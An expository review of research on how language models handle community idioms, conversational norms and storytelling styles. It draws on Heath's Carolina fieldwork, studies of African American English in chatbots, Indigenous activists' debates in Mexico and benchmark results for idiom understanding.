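# Representing a community's idioms, conversational style and storytelling norms in generative AI

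## What there is to represent, and how a language model learns it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Its text comes from language models, programs that learn from very large collections of writing how to continue a passage or answer a question. People use them in many languages for letters, homework and bedtime stories. Since about 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) have studied how well such systems serve people of different cultures. Much of that work tests whether the systems know facts about a culture, such as what people eat at a festival. A community's turns of phrase, conversational manners and idea of a good story are harder to define. A community here is a set of people who share ways of speaking and telling stories. It may be as small as a few streets, or it may cross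 national borders.

An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning a newcomer cannot work out from its words. *What No Bedtime Story Means* (Heath, 1982) describes parents in a Carolina mill community telling small children to "put it up", meaning to put something back in its usual place, without explaining the phrase. A proverb is a fixed saying that states advice or a general truth, often figuratively. Adults in the same community used proverbs to remind children of a story and make them compare it with what they had just done.

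A conversational norm is a shared expectation about what to say, and how directly, in a given social situation. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, give the Japanese example of *haragei*, or "belly talk", in which people leave the point unsaid and rely on long acquaintance to convey it. They treat it as an example of what the anthropologist Edward Hall called high-context communication, where much of the meaning comes from shared history, ritual and gesture. In low-context communication, speakers put that meaning into words. Hall described a continuum between the two, and a single position on it is a coarse description of a whole country such as Japan.

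A narrative norm is a shared expectation about how a story is built, what it is for, and who may tell it. In the mill community Heath studied, people told a story only after someone else had invited or announced it.

### Storytelling norms that researchers have described

Heath's fieldwork, described in her book *Ways with Words*, is good evidence that narrative norms are more than individual taste, though they sound vaguer than idioms. She compared three communities a few miles apart in the Piedmont Carolinas and gave them invented names.

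In Maintown, a cluster of middle-class neighborhoods, Heath worked with fifteen families in which the mother was or had recently been a schoolteacher. The mothers recorded their own children's talk. Adults let children older than two make things up as long as the result sounded like a book. They preferred stories that opened with the setting and the main character, a form that readers may assume all stories take.

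Roadville was a white mill community whose families had worked in textiles for four generations. A Roadville story had to be true and to have happened to the teller or someone present. It usually described a transgression and ended with a lesson. People there regarded a fictionalized account of a real event as a lie, and rejected Sunday School materials that moved Biblical events into a modern setting.

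In Trackton, a Black working-class community whose older members had grown up on the land, storytellers competed for the floor. A story usually started from a fact, which the teller embellished freely, and it went on for as long as the audience enjoyed it. Many stories had no point in the Roadville sense. Heath records that Lem, a boy of about two and a half, heard a distant bell and chanted briefly about the church he had visited the Sunday before. He began with "Way / Far / Now", asked his listeners whether they heard the bell too, and ended with "Far / Now". He didn't use "once upon a time", which Trackton preschoolers almost never heard, and he assumed that his listeners knew the scene.

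The differences had consequences at school. When teachers asked Roadville children to make up a story, the children retold one from a book. In *Sharing time* (1981), Michaels described a related mismatch in an ethnically mixed first-grade classroom, where children told the class about an object or something that had happened to them. Some told topic-centered stories, which stay with one object or event. Others, in her account mostly Black children, told topic-associating stories, which loosely link several episodes and leave the listener to infer their common theme. The teacher's questions helped the children who told topic-centered stories and tended to disrupt the others.

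Hyon and Sulzby (1994), in *African American kindergartners' spoken narratives*, found that low-income urban African American children told both topic-centered and topic-associating stories, contrary to what Michaels had assumed. The topic-associating style exists and has a describable structure, but a system that gave it to every Black narrator would be wrong about many of them.

Stories can also vary between communities in length and number of episodes. In *Haiku as a discourse regulation device* (1991), Minami and McCabe analyzed the conversational stories of 17 Japanese children aged 5 to 9. The stories were succinct and usually combined three separate experiences, even when follow-up questions encouraged the children to dwell on one. In *Rice balls and bear hunts*, they looked for the origin of this habit in how Japanese and North American mothers talk with their children. The 1991 sample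 was small, so its findings may not hold for Japanese children in general.

The most formal description comes from the anthropologist Benjamin Colby, who wrote a grammar for the folktales of the Arctic peoples then called Eskimo: Colby (1973), in *A Partial Grammar of Eskimo Folktales*, treated a plot roughly as a linguist treats a sentence. The basic unit is the eidon, a type of event that recurs in the tales of one people and genre. Colby, Kennedy and Milanesi (1991), in *Content analysis, cultural grammars, and computers*, work through a tale called "The Headband". Hunters fail to return from a trip (the eidon Villainy). An orphan receives a magical headband and arrows (Facilitation) and leaves to search for them (Departure). He kills an ogre, escapes a village of magical animals by making himself invisible, and comes home in triumph. Rules fix where each eidon may stand, with the arrow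 meaning "consists of":

- Move → Motivation, Response
- Response → Engagement, Resolution
- Engagement → Preliminary Action, Main Action
- Main Action → Attack, Struggle, Escape, Elimination, Deception

The top level of this scheme is nearly universal, since most stories raise a problem and deal with it. The lower levels, which specify the events that can fill each slot and their order, vary between communities. Colby and colleagues insist that the analyst build the categories from many tales and then test the rules on new tales of the same genre. To help, they were writing a program that compared the passages a person had marked as, say, a kidnapping with those a rule picked out, and counted hits, misses and false positives.

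An earlier case shows why the testing matters. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp found that 100 Russian fairy tales followed a single sequence of plot units, with minor variations, and he thought the sequence was universal. Later analyses of other peoples' tales suggested that it was specific to one time, place and genre. Colby and colleagues also doubt that folktales everywhere can easily be reduced to grammars. And a plot grammar covers only how a story is built, leaving out who may tell it and why, which made up half of the storytelling norm in Roadville.

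### Four levels of ability

A model can be good at one part of this and bad at another. Take "put it up" again. There are four different things a model might manage:

1. Recognizing the form. The model treats the phrase as a fixed expression and does not read it as an order to lift something.
2. Explaining it. Asked what the phrase means, the model answers that the child should return the thing to its usual place.
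3. Choosing the right moment. The phrase suits a parent clearing up after play, and would be odd in a letter from a bank.
4. Producing it unprompted, in a way members accept. Writing dialogue for a Roadville mother, the model uses the phrase where she would, and people from Roadville find nothing off about it.

The same scale applies to norms. A model might correctly label a story's style as Roadville or Trackton and explain why, yet still interrupt a Roadville conversation with a story nobody had asked for.

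Choosing when to adapt deserves its own level because the same words can have opposite effects. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) cites a study of Asian American high-school students who put on a "foreign speaker" style, which could be a way of accommodating immigrant parents or, among classmates, a form of mockery. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate knowing how to adapt to a culture from knowing when adapting is appropriate, and they see a frequent trade-off between the two. A system that adapts eagerly will sometimes stereotype. Pawar and colleagues note that most effort so far has gone into data and tests for particular contexts, and less into models that detect the context.

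Each numbered level needs its own test, because success at one does not guarantee success at those below it. At fourteen months, Lem repeated the ends of adults' sentences ("call back", "pick up on") with the right intonation but apparently without understanding them. A language model may likewise use an idiom fluently but explain it wrongly.

Not every community wants all four. Zhou and colleagues point out that some speakers want software to understand their dialect but not speak it. Some speech acts may also fail when a model performs them, however good the wording. Their example is an AI-generated podcast in which one host invites the other to think of old films "your grandma might watch". The line would build rapport between two people, but it doesn't when it comes from a program with no grandmother, and the listener has to find some other reason for it. Roadville's norm is stricter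 still, because a story must be true and must have happened to someone present. Nothing a model makes up would count as a story there, though a model might help a Roadville resident write down her own.

### How training works

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage gives a community's ways of speaking a different chance to get in.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers assemble a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, usually a word or part of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with what the writer wrote. The program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct piece more likely. The model can learn an idiom this way without anyone labeling it, as long as the idiom occurs often enough among words that show its meaning.

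That is an obstacle for low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, and for anything people do mostly out loud. Trackton's stories were told on porches. *Haragei* depends on what people leave unsaid, so a transcript would capture little of it. Pawar and colleagues report that researchers building models for particular languages and countries, including Korean, Irish and Basque, commonly filter public web collections for suitable text. This helps only where such text exists.

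A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions, as a web page of exam problems would. Later training stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with good answers, using the same process of guessing and adjusting as in pretraining. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better, and it becomes more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

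Both stages depend on somebody's judgment of what a good answer is. If the people comparing two stories grew up with Maintown's expectations, they may well mark down a story that has no setting and no clear end, without any ill will, and so rank a Trackton teller's best work as the worse of the two. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, as with much of mathematics, but no such program exists to check whether a story was well told by a community's own standards.

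### Why nationality and language are weak stand-ins

Few studies of culture in language models start from a unit as small as Roadville. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that explicitly mention culture, and found that 36% used nationality to separate one culture from another. Researchers also use language, religion and ethnicity. Nationality is convenient because large opinion surveys already sort people by country, including the World Values Survey, which researchers have turned directly into training data. A country name also fits easily into a prompt. With country labels, a team can compare dozens of groups on the same questions, while close fieldwork covers a handful of neighborhoods.

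Researchers list their choice of stand-in as a limitation in about 37% of the 57 papers, and in 28% they say specifically that it is too coarse to show variation within a group. Heath found such variation among three English-speaking American communities in one corner of the Carolinas, where Roadville and Trackton were as different from each other as either was from Maintown. Language labels are also too coarse, since they usually mean the standard variety and hide sociolects, the varieties of a language associated with social groups. The label "English", for example, hides African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many but not all Black Americans use.

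Nationality is also too coarse to describe communities within a country. Zhou and colleagues recount an exchange between two Latina students at an American high school. One challenges the other in Spanish, and the other answers in English that her Spanish "ain't all that". Both treat Spanish as a mark of being Mexican, but they disagree about who has the right to it. A nationality label would not capture the link to Mexico or the disagreement.

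Communities also change over time, a problem that 12% of the papers acknowledge. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's immigrant, working-class past, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. Heath's findings date from the 1970s, so a model that relied on her article for its picture of Trackton would be half a century out of date.

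Zhou and colleagues think that better labels would not fix this, because the problem is treating culture as a stock of facts. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which Mary Bucholtz and Kira Hall set out in 2005. In this view, people make and remake their identities as they talk by using ways of speaking that others associate with a kind of person, an association called indexicality. For example, saying "pop" for a fizzy drink suggests that the speaker comes from the American Midwest. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" itself becomes cultural knowledge, which can persist after the habit fades.

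From this they conclude that research using datasets mined from online talk about cultures primarily studies stereotypes, and only incidentally the cultures under discussion. Such a dataset records the beliefs of whoever was posting, perhaps a traveler with culture shock, and leaves out whatever nobody thought to remark on. The loss may be moderate for idioms, since people enjoy collecting and explaining them. It is probably worse for a rule like Roadville's about uninvited stories, which members follow without comment.

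The argument is strongest against statements of the form "in group X, people believe Y" and much weaker against recordings of members talking to one another. It also does not show that rules are useless. The rules in Colby's grammar give a definite description of one people's tales, provided that someone keeps checking them against new tales. Zhou and colleagues offer theory and no working system, and they concede that current methods are far from modeling culture as a process. For the near term they recommend the more modest aim of localization, in which developers first choose the application and the audience, then ask only what that audience needs from that application. For a health chatbot, they suggest, it may be more useful to define the audience by medical literacy than by nationality. The audience for a storytelling tool might be a parish, a generation or a diaspora, and an outside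 developer is badly placed to guess which.

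## Finding out whether the community wants it, and for which uses

Developers can ask a community what it needs, starting with which service people want, if any. A model might understand AAE but answer in standard English, answer in AAE, or write AAE on the user's behalf, as when a phone suggests the next words of a text message. Zhou and colleagues noted that some speakers want only a model that understands AAE and answers in standard English.

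Understanding is usually the least controversial use, and the need for it is clear. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of speech recognition systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM, which had error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. When a model writes in the user's name, it may change her AAE into standard English without asking. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. Someone who objects to them wants her own words left alone, but she may not want a chatbot to talk to her in AAE.

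### Where Black Americans want AAE from a model

Sandoval and colleagues put the question to 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. They described seven everyday scenarios, including an assistant for work, an assistant for personal tasks, a customer-service bot, autocomplete for email and for text messages, and a teaching avatar. For each scenario, participants picked one of five answers:

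- The model should always use standard English.
- It should always use AAE.
- It should detect the user's variety and match it.
- It should offer a setting for switching between the two.
- No preference, as long as the system works.

Participants most often chose standard English or the switch. They leaned toward standard English in formal or task-focused settings, particularly for email. They were more open to AAE in casual and personal settings, where they wanted to decide for themselves when to use it. They found automatic matching more acceptable for text messages than elsewhere.

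The caution about email is understandable because employers and schools have long discriminated against people who speak or write AAE, and an email goes out under the user's name. Someone who chooses standard English for email may be thinking of the recipient's prejudices and have no objection to AAE itself.

The researchers recruited all 104 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 81 had attended at least some college. People who avoid this kind of technology are probably missing from the sample. None of the five authors identified as Black American, and only one was familiar with AAE. They tried to reduce this gap by piloting the survey with Black Americans.

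### How convincing the models' AAE was

In the second half of the study, 228 Black American annotators judged how well models write AAE. Each annotator read the start of a passage and then its continuation, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the continuation. The AAE passages came from tweets and from transcribed interviews in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). Public radio interviews supplied standard English for comparison. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. When the prompt contained only an instruction to write AAE, the models didn't follow it, refused or produced off-topic text, so the researchers added two to five real examples to each prompt.

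Annotators rated their agreement with six statements, which the researchers scored from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For the interviews, they agreed that the models' continuations sounded like something a Black American would say, with averages from 0.85 to 1.01, compared with 0.39 for the real speakers' words. On average, they did not find these continuations mocking or offensive. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that, with suitable prompts and examples, the models' AAE was about as authentic as transcribed Black speech.

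That conclusion needs care, because the models also used more dialect features than the real speakers did. Asked whether a continuation contained AAE features, annotators gave GPT-4o mini an average of 1.18 and the real interviewees 0.18. Real speakers vary widely in how many of these features they use, and a stretch of ordinary talk may have very few. A text crowded with them is easier to recognize as AAE, which could raise its score for sounding Black without making it more like real speech. The transcripts also contained notes for things like laughter, which may have made the human text look odd.

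The comparison with tweets is weaker evidence about authenticity, because annotators on average disagreed that the real tweets contained any AAE features (-0.57). Llama's continuations of tweets were the only texts to average above zero on the statement that the text was like someone making fun of how some Black Americans speak, scoring 0.14 against -0.79 for the real tweets.

Individual outputs could be much worse than the averages. Mixtral continued one interview with a long run of respelled words such as "tuh", "dat" and "mah". Llama turned a speaker's remark about looking at a rental house into a speech about tough neighborhoods and building an empire. Annotators strongly agreed that both read as mockery. The spelling is an obvious reason in Mixtral's case. Llama's output used mostly ordinary spelling but invented a stock life story for the speaker.

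### Being addressed in one's own sociolect

Judging a passage is different from having a machine talk to you. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when an agent addresses them in their sociolect. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Queer slang is the words and phrases that LGBTQ+ people in the United States mainly use among themselves, many of which come from AAE.

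Each participant watched two short videos, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick, both full of details that viewers tend to miss. Participants then faced hard questions, such as what color watch a woman was wearing. The agent offered help in standard English for one video and in the participant's sociolect for the other. Participants could accept the offer or work out the answer alone. The researchers withheld the agent's answers, so participants could judge it only by how it spoke.

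GPT-4 had written the agent's lines in advance. It translated friendly, moderately confident phrases into AAE using real examples, and produced the Queer slang by imitating celebrities such as RuPaul. The researchers kept a phrase only if at least four of five checkers recognized the sociolect.

They had predicted that a familiar way of speaking would increase reliance and trust. The results below are effect sizes (*d*), which measure the gap between two averages relative to how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

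| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (share of offers accepted) | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08, p = 0.09) |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.245) |
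| Social presence (sense of connection with the agent) | No significant difference (0.05) | Higher with Queer slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference (0.009) |

According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but the difference was not statistically significant for Queer slang speakers. The figures exclude participants who did not perceive the agent as using the sociolect, leaving about 400 people in each group. Among AAE speakers, the results for five of the six measures go in the same direction, although only the overall preference is more than a small effect.

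Participants' comments suggest several reasons, which call for different responses. Some AAE speakers enjoyed the agent or said it talked like them. Another said it "sounds like a joke and not natural", which better AAE might fix. One disliked the idea of an AI using AAE at all, especially if the programmer wasn't Black, and better wording wouldn't resolve that objection. And one thought the agent didn't know how to speak "proper English", which reflects the old stigma against AAE. A developer who treated that comment as a simple preference would build the stigma into the product.

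The complaint about the joke concerns mockery, or how the system talks, while the complaint about the programmer concerns appropriation, in which an outsider takes up a way of speaking that belongs to people with a particular history. Basoah and colleagues attribute much of the AAE speakers' reaction to appropriation, reasoning that people use a sociolect partly to show who they are and that a program has no such identity. Their experiment can't separate the effect of appropriation from that of clumsy wording, because it included no agent whose AAE everyone accepted.

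The Queer slang speakers were far more positive about being imitated. The researchers tagged 32% of their comments with positive emotions about the sociolect agent, against about 4% for AAE speakers. One participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!", but others found the slang excessive or disrespectful. The gap may exist because people often learn AAE from their families as a first language, while most pick up Queer slang later in life. So a finding about one sociolect is a poor guide to another, even when the two share vocabulary.

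### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies differ enough that the annotators and the participants can both be right about AAE-speaking models, even though their results seem to conflict.

A factual quiz resembles the task-focused settings in which Sandoval and colleagues' participants leaned toward standard English. The models in that study also had more context, because they continued a real person's speech and had seen examples of the same kind of talk. The agent in the video experiment drew on ten AAE phrases written without any surrounding conversation. It used them with people who had just read a question in standard English and had not asked for AAE.

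Another difference is that the annotators read words that might have been a Black interviewee's own, while the participants in the experiment knew that a language model was addressing them. A line that is believable from an interviewee can still irritate people when it comes from software.

Neither team tested the option that was so popular in the survey, a system that lets users turn AAE on. The survey only described such a system, and participants in the experiment couldn't choose which language variety the system used. Neither team asked about stories, either. Someone who wants standard English from a quiz helper might want AAE in a story for her children, or might find it even more intrusive there.

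### Voice, and who controls the switch

In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), three models rewrote the chatbot's side of 100 dialogues in African American English (AAE) at low, medium and high strength. The dialogues covered customer assistance, commerce, healthcare, education and companionship. Twelve university students who had grown up with AAE and used it often then rated the text. They rated the standard English chatbot highest on every quality, by a wide margin for trustworthiness and for suiting its role, and ratings generally fell as the AAE grew heavier. Raters also noticed that most models sounded like a young man, although they had been instructed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman.

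The team also made a spoken version of the chatbot, with an African American voice based on a clip from CORAAL, and eight students rated it. With this voice and standard English wording, the chatbot scored higher than one with a standard American voice on ease of communication, similarity to the rater and raters' willingness to engage with it. Light AAE wording in the same voice also improved warmth ratings, but heavy AAE wording still scored poorly.

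The heavy versions averaged more than three pronunciation changes per turn, most of which a text chatbot can show only by respelling. Mixtral's "tuh" and "dat" had the same problem. A recorded voice can convey pronunciation without respelling, so a tool that tells stories aloud may need much less dialect in its script than a text tool seems to need. This idea still needs testing, because the eight raters all came from one university and were judging other people's conversations. Finch and colleagues call the gains modest.

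By late 2026, models could clearly switch varieties when asked. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent models the same requests in several varieties of English. When asked to match the user, the open model OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with under 1% by default. A high rate of features doesn't prove that the AAE is good, as GPT-4o mini's score of 1.18 suggests, but a setting that turned these features on could build on an existing ability.

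Whether users should have to find that setting is disputed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) argues that requiring this puts the burden of securing equal treatment on people whom the systems already serve badly. Measurements by Kou and colleagues support this argument. They found that five widely used chatbots adapt somewhat to British spelling without being asked, but hardly at all to AAE. On their scale, 0 means that a chatbot's replies ignore the difference between two varieties, and 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. The chatbots scored between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling and no more than 0.009 for AAE.

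Automatic matching would remove the burden, but the system would have to guess who someone is from a few lines of text and then imitate them well. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models complete posts from Reddit and YouTube communities of different social classes. The models adjusted their style only slightly and often produced an approximation or a caricature. Participants in the 2025 survey generally preferred choosing for themselves over detection, so a visible switch offered at the start looks like the better default for now. Kou and colleagues leave the question of matching to the speakers of each variety.

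### What users elsewhere want help with

Most of this evidence concerns one country and one language. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), from the language model company Cohere, reports a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. Cohere asked them which tasks they would like to use AI for more but avoid because it lacks cultural awareness. The top answers were creative writing, translation and writing to other people. Respondents also mentioned local information, legal and government matters, social media posts and medical questions.

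Among the 83% of respondents whose primary language was not English, nearly nine in ten said they switched away from that language when using AI, mostly to English and mainly because they expected better answers. Of all respondents, 63% said a model had violated their cultural norms at least once. For example, a German respondent complained about formality, and speakers of Hindi and Punjabi found that replies could seem impolite.

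Some of these complaints are about a model's failure to understand local speech, not its ability to imitate it. A speaker of Kajkavian Croatian asked in everyday local phrasing whether tram eleven was running and got no useful answer, though a model handled the nicknames of a Toronto subway line without trouble. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the user wanted the model to answer in Kajkavian.

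The sample is small and unusual. Cohere recruited respondents through social media and research communities. Half worked in technology or engineering, and 85% used AI at least daily. Almost none had given up on these systems or refused to use them. The survey also overstates one result. The 67% reported as agreeing moderately or strongly that AI would further marginalize or stereotype their culture includes everyone who chose the midpoint of a five-point scale. The survey is useful as a list of tasks to ask a community about, but it can't show how common each need is.

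### The right to refuse

These researchers all assumed that a system would exist and asked what it should do. Indigenous language activists in Mexico argue that a community should first decide whether one should exist. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) makes this case, drawing largely on Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist from the Ayuujk (Mixe) people of Oaxaca.

Aguilar Gil objects to treating a language as heritage, like a dance or a textile. A dance takes place at a particular time, but people use a language all day, to argue, to think and even to dream. They keep it alive by speaking it at school, in hospital and in court, and archiving it is no substitute. She points out that states encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages while leaving health care, justice and public administration to Spanish. She calls this show of accommodating linguistic diversity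 "glottowashing." A team that offers a community a storytelling model should take this seriously, because its model may be just the kind of app she describes.

Her objection is also economic. If digital technology were a collective good with fair access for all, she writes, nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages in AI. As things are, a company can take in a community's language and sell the result. Marco Martínez, another Ayuujk activist, sees no point in having the language in a system whose code belongs to someone else. He adds that reviving a language depends on planning and on older people passing it to younger ones, not on a model learning it.

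Speakers who met to discuss the matter held more varied views. Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) describes a forum of 47 activists who spoke more than 20 languages, where the organizers did not seek a common position. One participant, Verónica Aguilar, expected AI to repeat the folkloric picture of Indigenous people promoted in the last century, in which they all live in the countryside and are all good. She could imagine AI benefiting the language, but she rejected the values that came with it. Others wanted search engines, voice agents and translation tools that Indigenous speakers would run themselves.

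In May 2026, fifteen activists who work with Mayan languages met in Chiapas for a workshop. According to the organizers' own account, Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026), the participants were strongly interested in using AI to preserve their languages but unsure whether to give the models any data. They concluded that people should learn what AI is and deliberate about it before anyone holds training sessions that promote its use. They also defended the freedom to pause when others present AI as urgent and inevitable. It is hard for a project with a fixed launch date to accommodate a community that wants to wait.

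A switch in the settings does not meet this demand, because it gives each user a choice only after a developer has trained a model on the community's speech. If a few speakers supply recordings, the model can use the language with everyone, including outsiders, regardless of what the other speakers wanted. This is why the activists speak of a collective decision. Parts of Oaxaca have a tradition for making such decisions, which the thinkers Floriberto Díaz and Jaime Martínez Luna called *comunalidad*: a shared life of assemblies, community service and joint work on a common territory.

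### The cost of being left out

Refusal also has drawbacks that some members of these communities find unacceptable. On September 14, 2026, the Mixtec engineer Moisés Hilario López addressed Mexico's Chamber of Deputies in his own language. Saldaña and Méndez (2026) report in *They Want to Erase Us From the Digital Cloud* that he asked why nobody teaches AI Mixtec when it can learn English, French and German, and blamed a lack of political will. He told the deputies that Mixtec children hide their language to avoid mockery and that migrants to the cities are pressured to be ashamed of how they speak. He asked for public money to build living digital archives and to train models on the voices of elders.

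Cohere adds that exclusion can reinforce itself, because people who get poor answers stop using the tools, so developers receive less data from them and the next models serve them no better. This is plausible, but a survey of mostly daily users can't test it, and Cohere would gain from wider use.

A publicly funded model that Mixtec speakers controlled might satisfy both sides, since Hilario López asked the state to pay for the work and Martínez's complaint is about who owns the code. They still differ over timing and over how much a model can do for a language. If children speak Mixtec more readily once their phones support it, waiting is risky because the elders whose voices would train the model are growing old. If speaking it at home and at school matters more, a pause would do little harm and the money would be better spent on encouraging that.

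A team can at least ask in a way that lets people refuse. It can ask before anyone has collected recordings or settled licences, and ask separately whether a model should understand the community's way of speaking, reply in it, or write in it in the user's name. It can also describe the setting each time and include "none of these" among the answers. The 2025 survey of Black Americans had no such option, and the closest was a model that always used standard English.

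Who can answer depends on the community. An Oaxacan village with an assembly can say no on behalf of its members. Speakers of AAE or Queer slang have no assembly, so a developer has to rely on surveys and on organizations that represent only some of them. If 60% of a sample wanted a model that used AAE, that would be a reason to offer one as an option, but the other 40% would not have agreed to it.

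## Testing whether a model understands and can use idioms

A community that only wants a model to understand its members needs a different test from a community that wants the model to write letters or stories in its voice. Most idiom tests measure understanding, usually with multiple-choice questions that a program can mark quickly. A model can do very well on these tests and still write sentences that a native speaker has to discard.

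### One proverb, five questions

Egyptians have a proverb about not selling water in the water-sellers' quarter. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives its meaning as "don't try to outsmart the experts". Water-sellers once lived together and carried water from the Nile to sell in other neighborhoods, so a newcomer who tried to sell it where they lived found that everyone had plenty. The proverb is well known. It features in a popular song from 1966, and one later performance of that song has more than 132 million views on YouTube.

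A tester could build at least five questions from it:

1. Memory for the wording. The model sees the proverb without its last word and has to supply it.
2. Memory for the meaning. The model sees the whole proverb, with no context, and picks or writes an explanation.
3. Reading in context. The model sees someone use the words and has to give their meaning there. If a cook says them after a trainee has lectured the head chef about onions, the meaning is figurative. A history of Cairo might use the same words about a real trader, and then they mean exactly what they say.
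4. Choosing. The model sees the kitchen scene with a blank in it and has to pick this proverb over another one.
5. Production. The model writes the kitchen scene itself, and nobody has mentioned proverbs.

A model can answer the first question by reciting memorized text, and the second if its training data included a dictionary of proverbs. The third question needs scenes where the proverb is meant literally as well as scenes where it is meant figuratively, because a model that always gives the figurative meaning will get every figurative scene right without using the context. Only the last two questions help show whether a model could use the proverb.

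### Choosing an idiom and recognizing its meaning

Attia and colleagues tested 22 models on 394 English proverbs, 198 proverbs from 20 varieties of Arabic, and Kinayat, their own collection of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms. For each expression, a model chose between the correct explanation and a false one written by GPT-4.1. The average accuracy was 90.86% for the English proverbs, 86.57% for the Arabic proverbs and 76.29% for the Egyptian idioms.

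With two options, random guessing would score 50%. A model that answers a fraction *k* of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest, would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. By this rough formula, *k* was about 82% for the English proverbs, 73% for the Arabic ones and 53% for the Egyptian idioms, so the gaps are wider than those between the raw scores.

The models supplied the last word of 75.43% of the English proverbs but only 10.65% of the Arabic ones, so they had memorized far less of the Arabic. They could still choose the right explanation for most of the Arabic proverbs, which means that a model can often work out the meaning of a saying it can't recite, or at least reject a poor explanation.

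To test whether the model could use idioms, the researchers took 150 of the more familiar Egyptian ones and wrote a sentence containing each. They then blanked out the idiom and gave the model two candidates to choose from. The table compares this task with two tests of understanding on the same idioms.

| Task | Average of 22 models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the idiom that fits a sentence | 64.45% | 85.33% | 84.00% |
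| Choose the explanation, seeing only the idiom | 78.52% | 95.33% | 95.33% |
| Choose the explanation, seeing the idiom in a sentence | 89.18% | 96.67% | 96.67% |

Models scored about 14 points lower when choosing the idiom than when choosing its explanation. After the same correction for guessing, the average model's accuracy was about 29% at choosing the right idiom for a sentence and 57% at choosing the right explanation for an idiom.

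Some of this gap may come from how the wrong answers were produced. In the test of use, a native speaker picked a plausible wrong answer from the collection. In the tests of understanding, GPT-4.1 wrote the false explanation, which may be easier for a model to rule out. Still, the idioms that the largest number of models got wrong were largely different in the two tasks, which suggests that the tasks measure partly separate abilities.

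Models may misjudge an idiom's tone, and a speaker who knows what an idiom means but not that it is an insult could offend someone by using it. Three native speakers labeled each of 150 idioms as positive, negative or neutral, and agreed unanimously on 104. On those 104, models matched the speakers' labels 50.10% of the time on average, and 72.21% when they were given the explanation instead of the idiom.

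The idioms came from a 1949 book, so some may be out of date, although choosing the more familiar ones for the test of use reduces this problem. The models are also old, with the newest, Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, dating from 2025. The averages include several small models that scored close to chance. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how well a current model knows Egyptian idioms than it is that a model's ability to understand idioms can differ from its ability to use them.

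### Literal and figurative readings

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use context to interpret idioms. Its dataset, MIDI, contains 2,278 idioms that native speakers collected in 18 languages and dialects. About 80% of these idioms can also be meant literally, and for those MIDI includes both literal and figurative uses. Each use appears once in a single sentence and once in a short dialogue. The model chooses among four meanings: the real figurative one, the real literal one, and a false version of each.

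The researchers also ran a memory test, in which the model saw the idiom alone and had to pick its figurative meaning.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative meaning, no context | 95.0% | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Figurative use in context | 96.4% | 90.9% | 84.7% |
| Literal use in context | 50.8% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| All uses in context | 75.5% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

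Gemini's score fell from 95.0% to 75.5% when it had to interpret the idioms in context, and the whole drop came from literal uses. The likely cause is a bias toward figurative readings. Without context, and with only the literal and figurative meanings to choose from, Gemini chose the figurative one 89.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 77.4% of the time. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference. It recognized far fewer idioms than Gemini but scored highest of all nine models on literal uses, at 64%.

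This habit may do little harm in ordinary conversation, where many idioms are rarely used literally. It matters more for jokes and children's stories, which often play on both meanings. More exposure to an idiom may not correct the habit. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) tested models on English idioms in literal and figurative contexts, and 9 of the 13 models analyzed were not consistently more accurate on common expressions than on rare ones.

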